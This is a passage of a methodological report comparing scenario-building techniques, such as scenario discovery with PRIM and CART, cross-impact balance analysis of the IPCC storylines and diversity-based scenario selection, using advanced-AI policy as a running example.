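Finally, other people can repeat the analysis. In a well-known early application, Bryant and Lempert (2010) tested a proposal to get 25% of US electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They ran a model 882 times with nine uncertain inputs to find out when the policy would cost too much. Bryant later shared the data, and EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* includes code to reanalyse it. One box from that analysis restricts three of the nine inputs and has a coverage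 of 76% and a density of 72%. Anyone can select a different box and see what they gain or lose. Choosing a box is still a judgement, so the analyst should report the reasons for it.

### What the model and the threshold decide

Like cross-impact balance, scenario discovery can select only from factors that somebody has already included, and adding a mechanism to a simulation is usually harder than adding a descriptor to a matrix. The results also depend on the range the analyst chooses for each input. An input with a narrow range will seem unimportant, and a policy that fails in 20% of the runs doesn't necessarily have a 20% chance of failing.

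Comparing several models shows how much the results can depend on the model. Baader and colleagues also sorted 56 climate scenarios from six models into four storylines and found that the storylines corresponded closely to the models. For example, all the scenarios from two of the models belonged to the same storyline. They call such patterns "model fingerprints". A team that used only one of these models could mistake its fingerprint for a feature of the future.

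The dimensions also depend on the definition of failure. Suppose a model calculates the harm under the licensing law as 10 × growth + 4 × diffusion of access, where both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table gives the coverage and density of three boxes.

| The law fails if harm exceeds | Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Growth above 0.3 | 93% | 93% |
| 12 | Growth above 0.9 | 75% | 38% |
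| 12 | Growth above 0.85, diffusion above 0.7 | 78% | 86% |

With the lower threshold, growth alone separates the runs so well that the analyst would probably leave access out. With the higher one, harm exceeds 12 only if access is also fairly diffuse, so no limit on growth alone can raise the density above 50%. One official would therefore get one dimension and the other would get two from the same model.

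A different policy could change the dimensions too. If the government paid for defences against misuse instead of licensing developers, failure might depend mostly on how quickly hospitals and power companies adopted the defences. An official comparing both policies would have two sets of dimensions and need to combine them. Because the method chooses dimensions for their bearing on a particular decision, it is less suitable for scenarios that many organisations will use for different purposes. Analysts should at least repeat the search with several thresholds and report which inputs remain important.

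Baader and colleagues raise the more basic objection that grouping scenarios by uncertain inputs gives decision-makers limited insight, because nobody can know in advance which values will occur. They build their storylines around outcomes that policy can influence instead, such as the share of heating that runs on electricity. This helps with choosing a direction, but it changes what the set is for. A government that wants to know whether its plan will survive events it can't control still needs the uncontrollable inputs as dimensions.

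The number of runs can also be a problem. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (Torres Lahoz, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb based on the measure

**J = n^(1/k)**

where n is the number of runs and k the number of inputs. J should be at least between 1.5 and 3. With nine inputs, Bryant and Lempert's 882 runs give a J of about 2.1. With 20 inputs, a J of 1.5 requires about 3,300 runs, and a J of 3 requires about 3.5 billion. Torres Lahoz and colleagues, who studied when more vegetation would fail to reduce stress in Copenhagen, propose adding new runs in and around the box that PRIM has found instead of spreading them evenly. This should save time if the first box is roughly in the right place.

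### How the algorithms compare

The main alternative to PRIM is CART (classification and regression trees), which repeatedly splits the runs at a threshold on a single input until each group is mostly successes or mostly failures. According to Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, the first comparison of the two, in 2008, found neither superior. PRIM can restrict too many inputs or combine separate regions in one box, while CART can produce more boxes than an analyst can interpret.

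Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen reached a similar conclusion from their own tests on 286 runs of a world economy model, already sorted into five classes by an earlier study. PRIM, applied to one class at a time, found a short description of each, although its box for one class contained only 13 of that class's 28 runs. CART divided the runs into 15 boxes. A new version of PRIM that handled all the classes at once found no clear description of three of them. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen suggest using all three approaches and combining the results.

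Changing the rule by which PRIM picks the next slice to remove gave clearer results. The simplest rule ignores how many runs a slice contains, so PRIM tends to remove whole categories, such as one of six economic growth paths, and loses many failures with them. In 20,000 runs of a European energy model with 46 uncertain factors, rules that took the loss of runs into account gave better combinations of coverage and density. This matters for AI scenarios because many of their descriptors would be categories.

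In *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016) tried another improvement, running PRIM many times on randomly selected inputs and combining the results. In three published cases, this version performed better on new data and was less likely to fit accidental patterns. This is probably more useful for choosing dimensions than a few extra points of coverage, because an input that matters only in one sample makes a poor axis.

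Much of this evidence comes from tests that researchers designed for a single algorithm. *REDS* (2019) proposes training a fast approximation of the model to supply extra data. It also lists requirements for a meaningful evaluation and finds that various earlier studies don't meet them. In *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (2026), ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel describe all four earlier comparisons they know of as ad hoc, including the one by Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen.

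Their remedy is a benchmark with a known correct answer. It consists of eight shapes, five in two dimensions and three in three, including a star, a sine wave and a saddle. Points inside a shape count as the outcome of interest. The shapes have slanted or curved edges, which are hard to describe with boxes. Researchers can blur the edges and add irrelevant inputs, up to a total of 30.

To demonstrate the benchmark, ter Horst and colleagues compared PRIM and CART with HHCART(D), a tree algorithm that can make slanted cuts. They used two of the shapes, a rotated rectangle and a barbell, with 10,000 points each and moderately blurred edges.

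| Shape | Algorithm | Coverage | Density | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rectangle** | PRIM | 79% | 80% | 1 |
| | CART | 70% | 86% | 3 |
| | HHCART(D) | 80% | 84% | 2 |
| **Barbell** | PRIM | 68% | 93% | 2 |
| | CART | 77% | 90% | 4 |
| | HHCART(D) | 88% | 79% | 1 |

Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice. HHCART(D) had slightly better coverage and density than PRIM for the rectangle, so the conclusion depends on interpretability. HHCART(D) needed two regions for a simple rectangle, and its single region for the barbell requires four inequalities that each combine both inputs. A rule such as "0.6 × growth − 0.4 × regulation is at most 2.5" would be hard to explain to an official and harder to turn into an axis. This is a sensible reason to prefer PRIM, but ter Horst and colleagues judged interpretability from the number of regions and the form of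 the rules, without asking any users. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) did test such scenarios on people, in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*.

The demonstration also leaves out the most important test for choosing dimensions, which is whether the algorithms can reject irrelevant inputs. Both shapes have only two inputs, and both matter. The benchmark includes such a test, but ter Horst and colleagues ended their comparison before that stage because HHCART(D) had already done too poorly. The published figures therefore show how well each algorithm draws a boundary when the dimensions are already known, but give little evidence of how reliably it would find two important uncertainties among thirty.

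### Scenarios from the course of events

Marking each run as a success or failure leaves out how the run reached that result. Two AI futures could end with the same amount of harm, one after a steady rise and the other after a crisis and a recovery, and a government would need to prepare for them differently.

In *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024) instead group runs by how their outcomes change over time. They ran a model of a fictional protest movement 1,000 times with 20 uncertain inputs, and tracked the number of protests and the number of experienced protesters. A clustering algorithm sorted the runs into five groups whose curves had similar shapes, even if the rises and falls came at different times. Steinmann and colleagues then selected four influential inputs and used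 PRIM to find a box for each group.

| Group | Course of the movement | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waves** | Surges, almost dies out and returns | 67% | 82% |
| **Hidden threat** | Few protests but a lasting core of members | 61% | 76% |
| **Intensity** | Stays highly active | 51% | 27% |
| **Indifference** | Never gains momentum | 30% | 81% |
| **Flickering** | Repeatedly gains and loses support at a low level | 56% | 81% |

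Two inputs separate the five boxes with little overlap: how abrupt the event that sets off the protests is, and how quickly new protesters become exhausted. These inputs could serve as the axes of a scenario set. None of the five stories is simply the best or worst case, which is an advantage over the bipolar sets that cross-impact balance can produce.

The boxes explain some groups much better than others. Nearly three quarters of the runs in the "intensity" box belong to other groups, so the inputs don't reliably predict the future that police would probably worry about most. Another 321 of the 1,000 runs fall into none of the boxes. Steinmann and colleagues explain that these runs come from regions where the groups mix, and aren't fundamentally different from the others. They could have covered more runs by accepting a lower density. They also chose the number of groups themselves, and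 their clustering isn't designed to maximise the differences between the scenarios, as some other methods are.

### What AI scenarios would need

Lempert (2016) describes a study of the Colorado River that tested strategies over 24,000 possible futures. The client already had a hydrological model, and the analysts used it to calculate 26 measures of performance, from water supply to recreation. The model's users could disagree about the future climate and still accept how it simulated the flow of water between reservoirs.

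A similar study of advanced AI would need a model whose inputs and outcomes people accept, which is where the camps in the AI risk debate differ most. They disagree about how capabilities lead to harm as well as how fast capabilities will grow. Steinmann and colleagues assume, for their fictional case, that everyone involved accepts the model. If a concerned expert built the AI model, the sceptics would probably reject its dimensions along with its equations. The users would also have to agree on what counts as failure.

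One possible solution is to let each camp build its own model and run the same policies through both. An input that separates success from failure in both models would be a strong candidate for a dimension, while one that matters in only one model may only reflect its builders' assumptions. Another is to start with narrower questions that people can agree on more easily, such as how many developers a licensing law would cover at different rates of growth in computing power. A model of that question could supply one or two well-founded dimensions, but the team would have to get the others from experts or a workshop.

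## Do formal methods give more consistent scenarios?

Users of cross-impact balance (CIB) commonly report that it makes scenarios more consistent, but very few studies compare it with other methods. In *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020) examined 16 projects that combine storylines with energy models. They noted that little comparative analysis of this practice exists, and don't think any one method of writing storylines is ideal for every project. In the closest thing to a test, researchers used CIB to score storylines that a group had written intuitively.

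### Re-scoring the IPCC's storylines

In 2000 the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, published the SRES, a set of emissions scenarios for the 21st century. The writers started from four storylines: a world of rapid economic growth (A1), a divided world of self-reliant regions whose population keeps rising (A2), a converging world with a cleaner economy (B1), and a world that relies on local solutions (B2). Using six computer models, the teams turned these storylines into 40 quantitative scenarios, with 17 for A1, six for A2, nine for B1 and eight for B2. They grouped the A1 scenarios by energy source, with three relying on coal, three on oil and gas, eight on a balance of sources, and three on non-fossil energy (a group called A1T).

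The writing team used its own judgment to assess consistency. For example, it used the same low population projection in two of the storylines. The IPCC explains that this means only that the team considered low population growth consistent with both storylines, not that such growth is more likely. The team assigned no probabilities to the scenarios.

Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) applied CIB to this set in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*. According to Kosow (2016), in *The best of both worlds*, they reconstructed the storylines' assumptions about how their factors influence one another, then asked how different the set would have looked if its writers had used CIB instead of intuitive logics. Their matrix therefore shows how later researchers understood the IPCC's assumptions. The IPCC writers could not have supplied the scores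 themselves in 2000, because Weimer-Jehle developed CIB a year later.

CIB can grade scenarios as well as pass or fail them. For each descriptor, the analyst takes the impact score of the chosen outcome and subtracts that of its strongest rival. The lowest of these differences is the scenario's consistency score. In the notation of *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain*, with Θᵢ(s; z) for the impact score of outcome s of descriptor i in scenario z, it is

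**Γ(z) = minᵢ [Θᵢ(zᵢ; z) − max Θᵢ(s; z)]**

where the maximum runs over the rivals s of the chosen outcome zᵢ. A scenario that scores zero or more is fully consistent. In the AI example, fast growth with diffuse access and strict regulation scores −6, because diffuse access has an impact score of −3 and concentrated access has +3.

Schweizer and Kriegler found that the four main storylines vary widely in consistency. Many fully consistent combinations were missing from the IPCC's set, and one type of highly carbon-intensive storyline was underrepresented. Two years earlier, in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, Schweizer had reported similar results from a doctoral thesis. Some highly carbon-intensive futures were perfectly consistent and remained so when the scores changed, and their emissions might exceed those the IPCC had discussed. The A1T scenarios, which have the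 lowest emissions, were much more sensitive to such changes. They became substantially more consistent when Schweizer assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence on the energy system.

The 40 scenarios do include some carbon-intensive futures. Six belong to the two fossil-fuel groups of A1, which the IPCC merged into one in its summary for policymakers. But the number of consistent combinations of a certain type depends partly on how the analyst divides the descriptors. If coal and gas are separate outcomes, there may be two consistent carbon-intensive scenarios, while a single "fossil fuels" outcome would produce one. The robustness of the missing futures is therefore better evidence of a gap than their number.

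Schweizer concludes that some of the storylines are less plausible than others as descriptions of long-term trends, although the IPCC had presented them all as equally plausible. On this interpretation, the consistent storylines describe self-reinforcing trends, and the inconsistent ones describe unstable periods of transition. This is a reasonable argument against giving all the storylines the same status, but a weaker one for dropping the inconsistent ones, because a climate ministry is trying to bring about such a transition.

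Schweizer also says the analysis anticipated observations that global emissions were following the IPCC's highest rates. The papers cited for those observations appeared between 2006 and 2008, before Schweizer finished the thesis in 2010, so this was not a prediction. A few years of fast emissions growth are also weak evidence about which storyline will describe a whole century.

### Whose rules a scenario breaks

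The re-analysis scores intuitive storylines on the measure that CIB was designed to satisfy. Weimer-Jehle describes the faulty parts of an inconsistent scenario as violating the "rules" coded in the matrix. A low score therefore shows that a storyline conflicts with one matrix, but not which of the two is wrong.

The AI example shows how much can depend on the matrix. The original panel gave fast capability growth a score of +1 for promoting strict regulation, perhaps because fast growth alarms governments. Suppose a second panel thinks that governments will respond to fast growth by relaxing their rules to avoid falling behind other countries. It changes the score to −2 for strict regulation and +2 for light regulation, and leaves everything else the same. The table compares the two scenarios the algorithm selected from the first matrix with the four a workshop would write using growth and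 access as axes and assuming light regulation throughout.

| Scenario (growth / access / regulation) | Selected by | Consistency, first panel | Consistency, second panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast / concentrated / strict | CIB | 0 | −2 |
| Slow / diffuse / light | CIB and workshop | 0 | 0 |
| Fast / concentrated / light | Workshop | −4 | +2 |
| Fast / diffuse / light | Workshop | −2 | −2 |
| Slow / concentrated / light | Workshop | −4 | −4 |

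An analyst with only the first matrix would report that the workshop's scenarios vary widely in consistency and that the set lacks a consistent future with strict regulation. Under the second matrix, that future is inconsistent, and the workshop's fast/concentrated/light scenario scores highest of all. The workshop participants may have shared the second panel's view of how governments behave.

Slow growth with concentrated access and light regulation fails under both matrices, so the criticism of that scenario is stronger. For the same reason, Schweizer's finding about carbon-intensive futures is more convincing than the finding about A1T, because changing the scores affected only the A1T finding. Analysts could extend this test by asking several panels to fill in the matrix independently and reporting where their verdicts agree. Simulated panels like those of Ross and Ross would be a cheap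 way to do this, provided that different language models played them.

Defenders of CIB can reasonably answer the charge of circularity by pointing out that critics can correct an explicit matrix. Schweizer did something similar by strengthening the assumed influence of environmental policy, then recommended that future scenarios include energy and emissions policies as explicit factors. Kemp-Benedict (2012), in *Telling better stories*, a commentary on the re-analysis, also concluded that CIB should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios.

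This reply supports the use of a matrix, but it doesn't show that the IPCC's writers made mistakes. They may have had good reasons that the scores don't reflect. For example, a storyline might assume that public values change in a way that makes clean technology attractive without much help from policy. This storyline will look inconsistent unless the matrix includes public values. Similarly, adding public investment to the AI matrix gave the fast-growth scenario support that the original panel had overlooked.

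The claim about consistency isn't circular if it means that people who write scenarios intuitively contradict *their own* beliefs, because they can't keep track of so many influences. This is quite likely, since even a small scenario is surprisingly hard to repair by hand. Weimer-Jehle points out that replacing every losing outcome with the strongest one usually doesn't make a scenario consistent, because the changes cause new contradictions elsewhere. In the AI example under the first matrix, slow growth and concentrated access both fail when regulation is light. Changing them to fast growth and diffuse access makes diffuse access fail. Restoring concentrated access then makes light regulation fail. The scenario becomes consistent only after a third round of changes, so a workshop group that stops after the first will wrongly think it has solved the problem.

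To test this version, a researcher would have the same people write scenarios intuitively and then score the influences, without seeing how the scores would affect the result. If their scenarios were inconsistent according to their own matrix, they would have contradicted themselves. The IPCC re-analysis comes fairly close to this test, since it tried to recover the writers' assumptions from their work, but the writers had no chance to check the scores.

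Some evidence of contradictions doesn't rely on CIB. Volkery and colleagues, whom Kosow cites, reported that the storylines of PRELUDE, a European land-use project, rested on mutually inconsistent assumptions, possibly because separate groups had developed them further. Stakeholders and modellers also had trouble reaching a common understanding when they turned the stories into numbers. Kosow considers this evidence vague because Volkery and colleagues didn't define consistency or explain how they measured it. Still, it suggests a simpler remedy than an algorithm, in which one person reads all the stories and checks that they use the same assumptions about causes.

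More recently, in *Using Cross-Impact Balance Analysis to Quantify the Internal Consistency of Energy Transition*, Song, Zhang and Lu (2025) argue for using CIB to screen scenarios before modelling them. They point out that energy models often take their technological, political and social assumptions from separate sources. A scenario may therefore assume a rapid switch to electric cars without the grid to charge them, and the model will still produce a coherent set of numbers. Their argument is sensible, but they do not compare CIB with any other way of finding such gaps. They also acknowledge that the choice of descriptors and the scores are subjective.

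### Is objectivity the right standard?

CIB might still be better because it is more objective, even if nobody can prove that its scenarios are more consistent. Lloyd and Schweizer (2014) defend this view in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*. Climate models need estimates of future emissions, which come from scenarios of how societies will develop. Scenario writers have traditionally used very subjective methods to develop the reasoning that makes those scenarios plausible, so Lloyd and Schweizer conclude that projections of the future climate currently have a subjective basis.

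"Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research" distinguishes seven meanings of "objective" and argues that cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) is more objective than the traditional approach. A method can be objective in one sense but not in another. If objectivity means that other people can inspect the reasoning, CIB has a clear advantage over an undocumented discussion. If it means that different people would reach the same result, the advantage is smaller. Anyone who runs the algorithm on the same matrix of scores will get the same scenarios, but two panels may well produce different matrices. If it means describing something that exists whatever people think of it, CIB can't do much better than a workshop, because the scores record opinions about a society that doesn't exist yet.

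Lloyd and Schweizer also consider the opposing view, that "objectivity is unsuitable for the future". The future of a society depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, and some of those people may be reading the scenarios. There is no fact about regulation in 2040 for a panel to get right or wrong. On this view, a method that claims to be objective may make users think they have fewer options than they do.

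In reply, Lloyd and Schweizer argue that scientific assessments are a special case. Because these assessments are supposed to produce knowledge about how a real climate system responds, their scenario methods should be objective in all seven senses. This conclusion about scenario methods is the weakest step in the argument, because a climate model's result for warming at a given level of emissions doesn't become less objective if somebody invented the emissions figure. The figure's origin does matter when people treat the scenarios together as the range of what is likely to happen, because a subjective choice of scenarios then affects the projected range of warming.

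The argument is harder to apply to advanced AI, because AI scenarios seldom feed into a model of a physical system that works the same way whatever people believe. Outsiders should still be able to inspect the reasoning, however. Kosow, drawing on Armin Grunwald, treats scenario assumptions as statements people make in the present, based on a mixture of knowledge, expectations, fears and hopes. Outsiders can ask for the reasons behind such statements without assuming that the future is already fixed.

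### Two projects that used CIB

Kosow measured how well this works in practice. A scenario is *traceable* if a user can follow what the developers assumed about future developments, how they thought these developments influence one another, how they put each scenario together, and why they chose this set of scenarios. Kosow takes the idea from Parson that traceability can substitute for participation, because people who did not help develop the scenarios can then decide for themselves whether to use them.

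Kosow studied two projects that combined CIB with numerical models. One, a demonstration for Germany's environment agency, looked ahead to 2030. The other was the project on Lima's water supply. Kosow assessed traceability mainly through 32 interviews with modellers, scenario experts, members of the scenario groups and outside stakeholders, and consistency mainly by comparing successive versions of the scenarios. Kosow then rated both projects on a scale from 1 to 6.

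| | Germany 2030 | Lima 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| **Traceability** | | |
| Assumptions about future developments | 5 | 5 |
| Influences between developments | 2 for outsiders or non-experts, 6 for method experts | 2 for outsiders or non-experts, 6 for method experts |
| Composition of each scenario | 3 for outsiders or non-experts, 6 for method experts | 3 for outsiders or non-experts, 6 for method experts |
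| Choice of the set | 3, for experts only | 1, for the project's own experts only |
| **Consistency** | | |
| Within each scenario | 6 | 5 |
| Between the scenarios of the set | 6 | 4 |
| Between stories and figures | Does not apply | 4 |
| Between the underlying models | Not compared | 2 |

The first two ratings for consistency use CIB's own criterion, so they mostly confirm that the teams applied the method correctly. Lima lost points for the scenario whose computed structure the team had dropped. The ratings for stories, figures and models are more informative, since the algorithm doesn't guarantee consistency among these. In Lima, the match between stories and figures was mainly superficial. The team compared the CIB matrix with the water simulator only selectively, so a story and its figures could assume different things about how the system works.

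The ratings for traceability weaken the claim that anyone can inspect and correct a matrix. Method experts could follow nearly everything, but outsiders and non-experts had trouble seeing how the developments influence one another, which the matrix is supposed to make explicit. Even members of the scenario groups understood CIB only roughly. Part of the problem arose when writers turned the computed scenarios into stories and left out the influences. A ministry that receives only the stories therefore can't use the matrix to challenge them. Publishing the matrix with the written reasons for each score would help, although readers would still need someone to explain the balance calculation.

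Every project in the study used CIB, so the study can't show whether intuitive scenarios would have been harder or easier to trace. Kosow assigned the ratings alone, although two informants checked the report on each case. Kosow worked at the same Stuttgart research centre as Weimer-Jehle. This makes the critical findings more credible, since an evaluator with a stake in the method would have had little reason to exaggerate its problems. In the 2016 dissertation, Kosow adds that CIB took influence away from the modellers and the scenario group in Lima and left little room for creativity in the German project.

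### Coherent scenarios without an algorithm

Evidence from intelligence analysis suggests that people can avoid noticeable contradictions with simple qualitative techniques, without a formal method. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022) tested a technique in which an analyst lists the drivers of a situation, makes an assumption about each and writes a baseline scenario. The analyst then changes some of the assumptions to create alternatives.

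After training in the technique, participants wrote scenarios of what might happen in the six months after Turkey banned Syrian refugees from entering the country. They wrote three on average, typically a baseline, a best case and a worst case. Dhami and colleagues assessed the scenarios on completeness, relevance to the context, plausibility, coherence and transparency. The scenarios were significantly more likely to rate highly on coherence than on any of the other four criteria.

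This result is a reason to doubt that contradictions are the main weakness of intuitive scenarios. But it doesn't compare methods, since everyone used the same technique, and coherence may have scored higher only because its standard was easier to meet. The task also made consistency easier, because few developments have time to interact in the six months after a single event. Scenarios about a century of energy use or the development of advanced AI give writers many more opportunities to contradict themselves.

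The scenarios may also be coherent partly because they are incomplete, since writers can make a story coherent more easily if they leave out awkward factors. If so, a CIB analysis of the missing factors might reveal problems that a reader of the story couldn't see. Coherence in this sense also differs from CIB's criterion, because a story about the next six months can make perfect sense even if the influences in a matrix would eventually change some of the conditions it describes.

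The first scenario participants wrote was also more likely than later ones to be of high quality on relevance and transparency, while the type of scenario made no difference to quality. People may put most of their effort into the first scenario, or get tired. A workshop could counter this by having different sub-groups start with different scenarios.

*Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique* (Önkal and Dhami, 2025) applied the same five criteria to another quick method, again with migration as the subject. Defence and security organisations often use this technique because individuals and groups can learn it quickly. Önkal and Dhami examined how quality differs between best-case, worst-case and baseline scenarios, and how it relates to the order in which participants wrote them and the number of drivers they used. If coherence fell as participants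 used more drivers, this would support the argument that formal methods become more useful as scenarios become more complex.

Neither study included a group that used a formal method. Both were designed to assess techniques that analysts already use under time pressure, so it was enough to compare criteria, types of scenario and positions in the sequence. Adding a CIB group would also have changed the task considerably, because participants would have needed a common list of descriptors and time to score the influences. Someone would then have had to turn the computed combinations into stories before anyone could rate their coherence, and the quality of the writing could have affected the ratings by hiding contradictions in the combinations or introducing new ones. Even with shared writers and blind raters, a direct comparison would have to require every story to cover all the descriptors,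 so that nobody could avoid contradictions by leaving factors out. A matrix from a panel not involved in either method could provide a second measure of consistency.

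## Which methods cover a wider range of futures?

Two teams can use the same descriptors, write the same number of scenarios and still cover very different parts of the scenario space. Suppose both describe the future of AI with five yes/no descriptors, which gives 32 combinations, and write each scenario as five digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The first team builds a 2×2 matrix from the first two descriptors and holds the other three at "no", so its scenarios are 00000, 01000, 10000 and 11000. These differ from one another in only one or two descriptors. The second team writes 00000, 00111, 11001 and 11110, any two of which differ in at least three descriptors.

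No set of four scenarios can do better. Four scenarios form six pairs, and a descriptor can differ in at most four of them, which happens when two scenarios have a yes and two have a no. Five descriptors therefore produce at most 20 differences, an average of 3.3 per pair, so at least one pair must differ in three or fewer.

The second team's scenarios still fit a matrix. Its first and third descriptors occur in all four combinations, so the team could draw them as axes. The second descriptor matches the first, the fourth matches the third, and the fifth is a yes when exactly one of the two axes is a yes. A team that likes the simplicity of two axes can therefore get a diverse set if it deliberately varies the other descriptors instead of holding them fixed.

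### What the count leaves out

Some distant combinations may be impossible, and excluding them can eliminate most or all of the widely spaced sets. Of the 35,960 possible sets of four combinations, only 120 have every pair differing on at least three descriptors. If the team rules out diffuse access with strict regulation, as the earlier panel did, 24 of the 32 combinations remain but only 12 of the 120 sets. In all 12, concentrated access always comes with strict regulation and diffuse access with light regulation. A second contradiction between two of the other three descriptors leaves two sets. If the second contradiction is instead between one of those three and access or regulation, no set is left, and the team has to accept scenarios that are closer together.

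Other distant combinations may be irrelevant. Two scenarios can differ in three descriptors that don't affect whether a licensing law works, and an official would learn little from comparing them. The count also gives every descriptor the same weight. If a team splits access into who can download a model, who can modify it and who can afford to run it, one difference in access counts as three, even though the futures haven't changed.

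### How much of the space is consistent?

Climate researchers met these problems on a large scale when they prepared the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, the successors to the IPCC's storylines. They had already chosen two axes: how hard a society would find it to cut its emissions (mitigation) and to cope with a changed climate (adaptation). They planned five types of pathway, three in which the challenges are both low, both medium or both high, and two in which one challenge dominates. But nobody had established which social and economic factors determine a society's position on the axes, or whether consistent futures of all five types exist.

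In 2014 one team published a way to find out. It surveyed 74 experts, 25 of whom replied in time, and kept the 13 factors that about a quarter or more of respondents considered among the most important. These included income per person (84%), extreme poverty (76%) and population (68%). Another 19 experts then scored how the factors influence one another. This required 1,404 scores in total, but each expert supplied only the 108 to 216 that matched their field, and those who attended a workshop completed 108 in an hour or less. With three outcomes per factor, there were about 1.5 million combinations. The team used cross-impact balance to rank them all by consistency and studied the top 1,000.

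These 1,000 combinations included all five types, so the chosen axes had no empty regions, unlike the growth-by-access matrix in the AI example. However, the team kept combinations that fell short of full consistency by up to 9 points. The worst of the 1.5 million fell short by 93 or more.

The two challenges mostly went together. In 850 of the 1,000 combinations (85%), both were low, both medium or both high. Much of this agreement follows from how the team built the axes. Each axis is an average of several factors, and averages tend to fall in the middle. The two averages also share a factor, agricultural productivity. If the team had picked the outcomes of all the factors at random, at least 70% of the combinations would still have landed in the same three types. The 85% therefore suggests only a modest link between the challenges.

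The same futures can also look more or less diverse depending on how the axes are defined. When the team included the share of people living on coasts in the adaptation axis, fewer combinations counted as having low adaptation challenges and more as having high challenges of both kinds. The team considered this an artefact and left the factor out.

The most useful finding for choosing dimensions is that governance was poor in both types with high adaptation challenges and good in both types with low ones. This held when the team repeated the analysis with a second panel's scores. Governance is also easier to picture than "challenges to adaptation", so a team might prefer it as an axis. The finding on innovation was less reliable, because the two panels' scores gave different results. With the first panel's scores, a high capacity for innovation mainly made mitigation easier and did not necessarily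 help with adaptation.

The study can't show that workshop participants would have covered a narrower range of futures, because nobody gave a workshop the same 13 factors. But it does show that futures with similar positions on two axes can differ widely in other ways. For example, population growth could be low, medium or high within the pathway type with medium challenges, so a single story would leave out most of the futures of that type.

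### Selecting for difference

Once a team has a list of acceptable combinations, a program can choose a diverse set of them. In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) propose Scenario Diversity Analysis, which takes a list of variables with possible states and finds the sets whose scenarios differ most. They designed it to solve two problems they see in existing sets: conservatism, when all the scenarios stay close to business as usual, and imbalance, when a set mixes cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily.

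Carlsen and colleagues applied it to the IPCC's storylines and found that these were not maximally diverse. This criticism differs from the one about the missing carbon-intensive storyline, because a set can lack diversity even if no particular scenario is missing. It is also mild, because more than 99% of all sets of four in the five-descriptor example fall short of the maximum, and a group is unlikely to reach it without a program. How far a set falls short is more informative than whether it does. Carlsen and Talebian later assessed several scenario sets and found that the sets performed relatively well on diversity. They also point to a possible trade-off, since a larger set can cover more of the space but may add scenarios that largely repeat one another.

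Maximising the differences has a drawback that Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, set out to avoid. The chosen scenarios may omit some outcomes altogether, even though the participants considered them relevant and plausible. Their own method has four steps:

1. Experts score how well each pair of outcomes can coexist, from −3 to +3.
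2. A program averages these scores for every combination and keeps the most consistent ones, perhaps 1,000 or 10,000.
3. It looks for the smallest set that contains every outcome at least once.
4. If several sets are equally small, it prefers the one whose least consistent scenario is the most consistent.

In one of Seeve and Vilkkumaa's examples, an electricity company considers three factors with 36 combinations. The program selects four scenarios that each score 2.33 for consistency, and leaves out the two most consistent combinations, which score 3 and 2.67. It rejects another set of four with a higher average score because the weakest scenario in that set scores only 2. Covering every outcome therefore means accepting less consistent scenarios, and the scores show how much consistency is lost. Averaging can hide a serious contradiction between two outcomes, but they note that a team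 can use a scale on which a single contradiction rules out the whole combination.

A set of scenarios can include every outcome without covering the scenario space. With yes/no descriptors, two opposite scenarios include every outcome, and the program would stop there if both were consistent. The table shows this pair alongside the two sets from the start of the section. Five yes/no descriptors have ten outcomes, and there are 40 possible pairs of outcomes from different descriptors.

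| Set | Smallest difference | Outcomes included (of 10) | Combinations of two outcomes included (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matrix:** 00000, 01000, 10000, 11000 | 1 | 7 | 19 |
| **Opposites:** 00000, 11111 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| **Spread-out set:** 00000, 00111, 11001, 11110 | 3 | 10 | 36 |

The two opposites do best on the smallest difference and include every outcome, but they miss half of the possible pairs of outcomes. They may also be the familiar best and worst cases. The last column is probably the most useful measure for a team that worries about how its uncertainties interact, and it only requires counting.

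Seeve and Vilkkumaa also report how their tools were used to build scenarios for 2030 for Finland's National Emergency Supply Organization, which keeps vital production and infrastructure running in a crisis. The project group collected developments from existing reports and 20 expert interviews, picked the ten with the most impact and uncertainty, and gave each four outcomes. The program reduced about a million combinations to the 10,000 most consistent. It could then have searched for four scenarios that covered everything, but the organization wanted five, and wanted some to include outcomes that might not occur in any of the 10,000. The group therefore chose the scenarios by hand, using a map that places similar combinations close together.

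This was sensible, since the organisation knew which emergencies it had to prepare for. But the best-documented practical case therefore doesn't show how well the automatic selection serves its users. The map's two dimensions captured only about 31% of the variation among the combinations, and the third and fifth scenarios differed mostly in ways that it did not show. The clearest benefit was speed. In tests, the program searched 14 factors with four outcomes each, or about 268 million combinations, in less than ten seconds on a laptop, so a group could change its scores during a workshop and see the effect at once.

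*Quality Key Figures for Developing Future Scenarios* describes a related procedure for sets of three scenarios, which typically include a positive and a negative extreme. The procedure balances the scenarios' consistency and how easily they can be told apart against a third criterion, a normal distribution. A mechanical engineering company used it in eight workshops with its managing directors. The workshops are good evidence that managers will work with such quality figures, but they don't show that the resulting scenarios covered a wider range of futures.

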